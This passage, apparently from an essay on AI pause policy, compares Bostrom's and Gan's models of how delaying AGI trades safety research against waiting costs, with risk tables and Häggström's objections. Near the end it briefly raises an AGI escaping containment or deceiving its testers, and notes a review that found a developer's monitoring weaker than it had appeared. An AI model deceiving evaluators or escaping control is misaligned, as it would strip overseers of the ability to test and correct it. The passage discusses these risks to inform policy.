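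Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. In one version, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year for the five years before AGI exists. Once researchers have an AGI to study, progress is very fast for a few months and then slows as they solve the easier problems. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls like this:

| Period | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
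| Five years before AGI | 5% | 38.7% |
| First 3.6 months with AGI | 70% | 27.0% |
| Next year | 25% | 20.2% |
| Next five years | 5% | 15.6% |

The best pause lasts 1.3 years, as long as the period of fast progress. Its first 3.6 months reduce the risk by nearly 12 percentage points, while adding 3.6 months to the period before AGI would reduce the risk when AGI arrives by only 0.6 points. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan would be to skip the first five years and then pause. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before using it widely. But he chose these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them.

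In another version, researchers can test how dangerous the AGI is. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. A cap that expires on a set date lacks this flexibility.

Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. It may drive research into secret or military projects, or add paperwork without improving safety. Enforcing it could require a dangerous amount of state power, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom finds it less risky for a leading company to pause alone, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

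### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, though Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to future generations. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later, but Häggström thinks policymakers may treat the result as general advice.

The restriction greatly changes the answer. If the aim is instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the yearly loss from waiting is 0.1 per cent instead of 2.5. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38, if progress can continue that long. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best for this aim.

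The assumption of a 1,400-year life affects the best delay almost as much. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the best delay in the same example would be nearly 20 years.

Häggström's other objection concerns consent. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a small chance of everyone's death for the hope of living to 1,000. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built a superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick gain most from speed, while the young and healthy have more time to wait, but he does not discuss consent.

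People might also lose less under a cap than Bostrom's comparison suggests, because they would keep using the AI they already had. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its current level would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the economy roughly doubles each year during the slowdown. But a cap of 200 billion parameters or 10^24 FLOP would forbid new models that could do useful work today, so people would lose more of these benefits.

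### Whether companies would use the time for safety

A cap on model size does not require anyone to do more safety research. Companies could use their spare chips to serve customers, or to look for ways to make smaller models more capable.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a single company over 18 months. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the company develops AI at full speed. Safety research normally gets 5 per cent of the company's compute, and each month of this research reduces all later risk by 8.3 per cent.

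The table applies Gan's formula to a pause at the start of this period, after which the company continues at its old pace.

| Length of pause | All compute serves customers | Safety keeps its usual share | Capabilities compute moves to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Two weeks | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| Three months | 71% | 66% | 55% |
| One year | 57% | 40% | 15% |
| Ten years | 6% | 3% | 1% |

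A three-month pause devoted to safety lowers the risk slightly more than a one-year pause devoted to customers. Gan assumes that a company learns about safety from the models it already runs, so some learning continues even during a pause devoted to customers.

The numbers depend on one guess about the value of safety research. Gan chose that value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a year of delay would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, so that entry in the table is an assumption. The ten-year figures also assume that research never gets harder, which conflicts with Kokotajlo's doubt that a decade of human research would be enough.

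If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. In Gan's model, a rule that limits capabilities research to 7.7 per cent of compute and reserves 25 per cent for safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do research with much older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

This uncertainty also limits what a government can promise. Suppose it wants to keep the danger below about 5 per cent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. In the model, the most capable AI would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they would need about 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year.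 If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both goals.

If Gan's assumption is right, the cheapest policy he examines meets both. The company spends seven and a half months on safety alone, then resumes development with a larger safety share than before. Customers lose about 4 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but about half the value over the first two years. A government that wants to allow for research being only 69 per cent as productive must accept a 13 per cent loss over five years, and customers get nothing until development ends after 30 months.

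### A delay now or near AGI

Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about when to pause. Gan values an extra month, v, by comparing the danger that new knowledge removes with the danger of waiting:

v = m × A − w

Here m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the model already in use. At the start of the 18 months, with safety research at its usual share, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The value falls as less danger remains ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous. After about 16 months it is negative, and a pause does more harm than good.

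Gan also tested Bostrom's idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. The test used a one-year pause in which capabilities compute moved to safety. Tripling research productivity by the end of the period did not change the best starting date. Waiting became better only when half of the knowledge gained early also stopped applying to later models. The best date then moved to the tenth month, and the final risk was 27 per cent instead of 30.

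Part of the disagreement comes from where each model starts. Gan's model starts after AI has automated software engineering, so even his early pause would come later than a cap imposed today. Bostrom's late pause begins when somebody has an AGI but has not launched it.

The larger difference is whether it is safe to keep such a system while studying it. In Bostrom's main model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. In Gan's, a capable AI system is dangerous every month it is in use. If a company can contain an AGI securely, the last months before launch are the best time to study it. If the AGI can escape or deceive its testers, developers need to stop earlier. METR's review is a reason for caution, because examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

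A low cap imposed now would mostly add time before AGI, when researchers have only weaker models to study. That time is valuable for setting up inspections and working on faults in existing models, but Bostrom would expect it to do less for alignment than the same time near AGI. A higher cap, set just below AGI, would let researchers study more capable systems, but regulators would have to know where that level was, and companies would have to stop before reaching it.

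Governments can't easily save all of the delay for just before AGI, because they don't know when it will arrive and may need a year or more to pass and enforce a law. They may miss the months when a pause is most useful if they start too late, but if they start early and nothing goes wrong, voters may lose patience before those months arrive.
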